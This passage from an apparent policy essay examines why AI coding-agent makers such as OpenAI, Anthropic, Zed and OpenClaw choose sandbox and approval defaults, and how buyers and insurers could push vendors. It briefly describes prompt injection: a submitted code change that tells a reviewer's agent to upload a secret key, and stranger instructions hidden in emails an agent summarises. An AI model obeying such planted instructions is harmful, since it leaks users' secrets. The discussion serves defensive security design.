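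The agencies also want a person to approve actions where a mistake could cause serious harm, and they list network egress (outgoing traffic) as an example. An agent that asked about every connection would quickly cause the fatigue that Anthropic and Cursor describe. A sandbox that blocks most connections and asks about a few would follow the advice better. The agencies recommend both isolation and continuous monitoring, and a sealed virtual machine could provide isolation but make monitoring harder.

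NIST, the American standards agency, has a project on agent identity and authorization. As its title suggests, it concerns which identity an agent uses and what the agent has permission to do. The project matters for credentials, but it wouldn't determine whether a vendor turns on the sandbox.

Buyers could be more specific. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) includes an appendix of security questions for AI vendors, as well as sections on sandboxing and on demanding secure AI products. A purchasing department could add three questions of its own:

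1. Is the sandbox on in a fresh installation?
2. Which of the agent's tools run outside it?
3. Does the agent refuse to work if the sandbox cannot start?

A vendor that answered no to the first question might lose a contract, which would raise R. But large buyers may accept control over their own settings instead of a new default for everyone. A bank can already require Claude Code's sandbox for its own employees, so it doesn't need to ask Anthropic to change the general default. After Microsoft gave companies that kind of control over macros, it left its general default unchanged for another six years.

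Cyber insurance has the same weakness. An insurer could give companies a reason to turn on sandboxes by charging less when their agents run in one. Freelancers and home users, who benefit most from a default, are less likely to buy such policies.

### Why four makers chose differently

OpenAI gave Codex a default sandbox mostly because of problems with the alternatives. Windows users previously had to choose between constant approvals and full access. Wiesen considered both options poor, since constant approvals waste the time that an agent is meant to save, and full access removes oversight. The sandbox let Codex do routine work without constant approvals or full access.

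Zed similarly explains that approving every action is tedious, while an agent with complete freedom "can wreak havoc on your machine". It also argues that nobody can yet trust an agent to judge which actions its user would want. In its example, a contributor to an open-source project submits a change containing instructions that tell the reviewer's agent to upload a secret key. Zed says this has already happened.

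Anthropic launched Claude Code with approval prompts and later added the sandbox as an opt-in feature, built on software that was still a research preview. Its view that programmers can judge commands for themselves only partly explains these choices, because it also found approval fatigue among users. In these accounts, Anthropic doesn't directly say why the sandbox is still off by default, but the compatibility problems and the move to auto mode are plausible reasons.

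OpenClaw's makers describe it as a personal assistant for one trusted operator. It runs commands on the owner's computer without asking. They chose this for the user's experience and call it "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself". They are stricter about who can give the agent orders. Most chat channels send an unknown person a pairing code instead of passing the message to the agent. But the agent may still read a stranger's instructions in an email that the owner asked it to summarise.

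OpenClaw's rapid growth probably makes competitors reluctant to add restrictions. People want agents that finish long tasks on their own, and a blocked command is easy to notice in a product comparison. Vendors can still ship with a sandbox on, as Codex and Zed do, especially if it replaces permission prompts that users dislike.

More and more people will depend on the permissive setting. Some owners schedule agents to work overnight, when nobody is there to approve an exception. Cursor collected feedback while rolling out its sandbox over three months, but a new agent can gain users much faster than that, as OpenClaw did in January.
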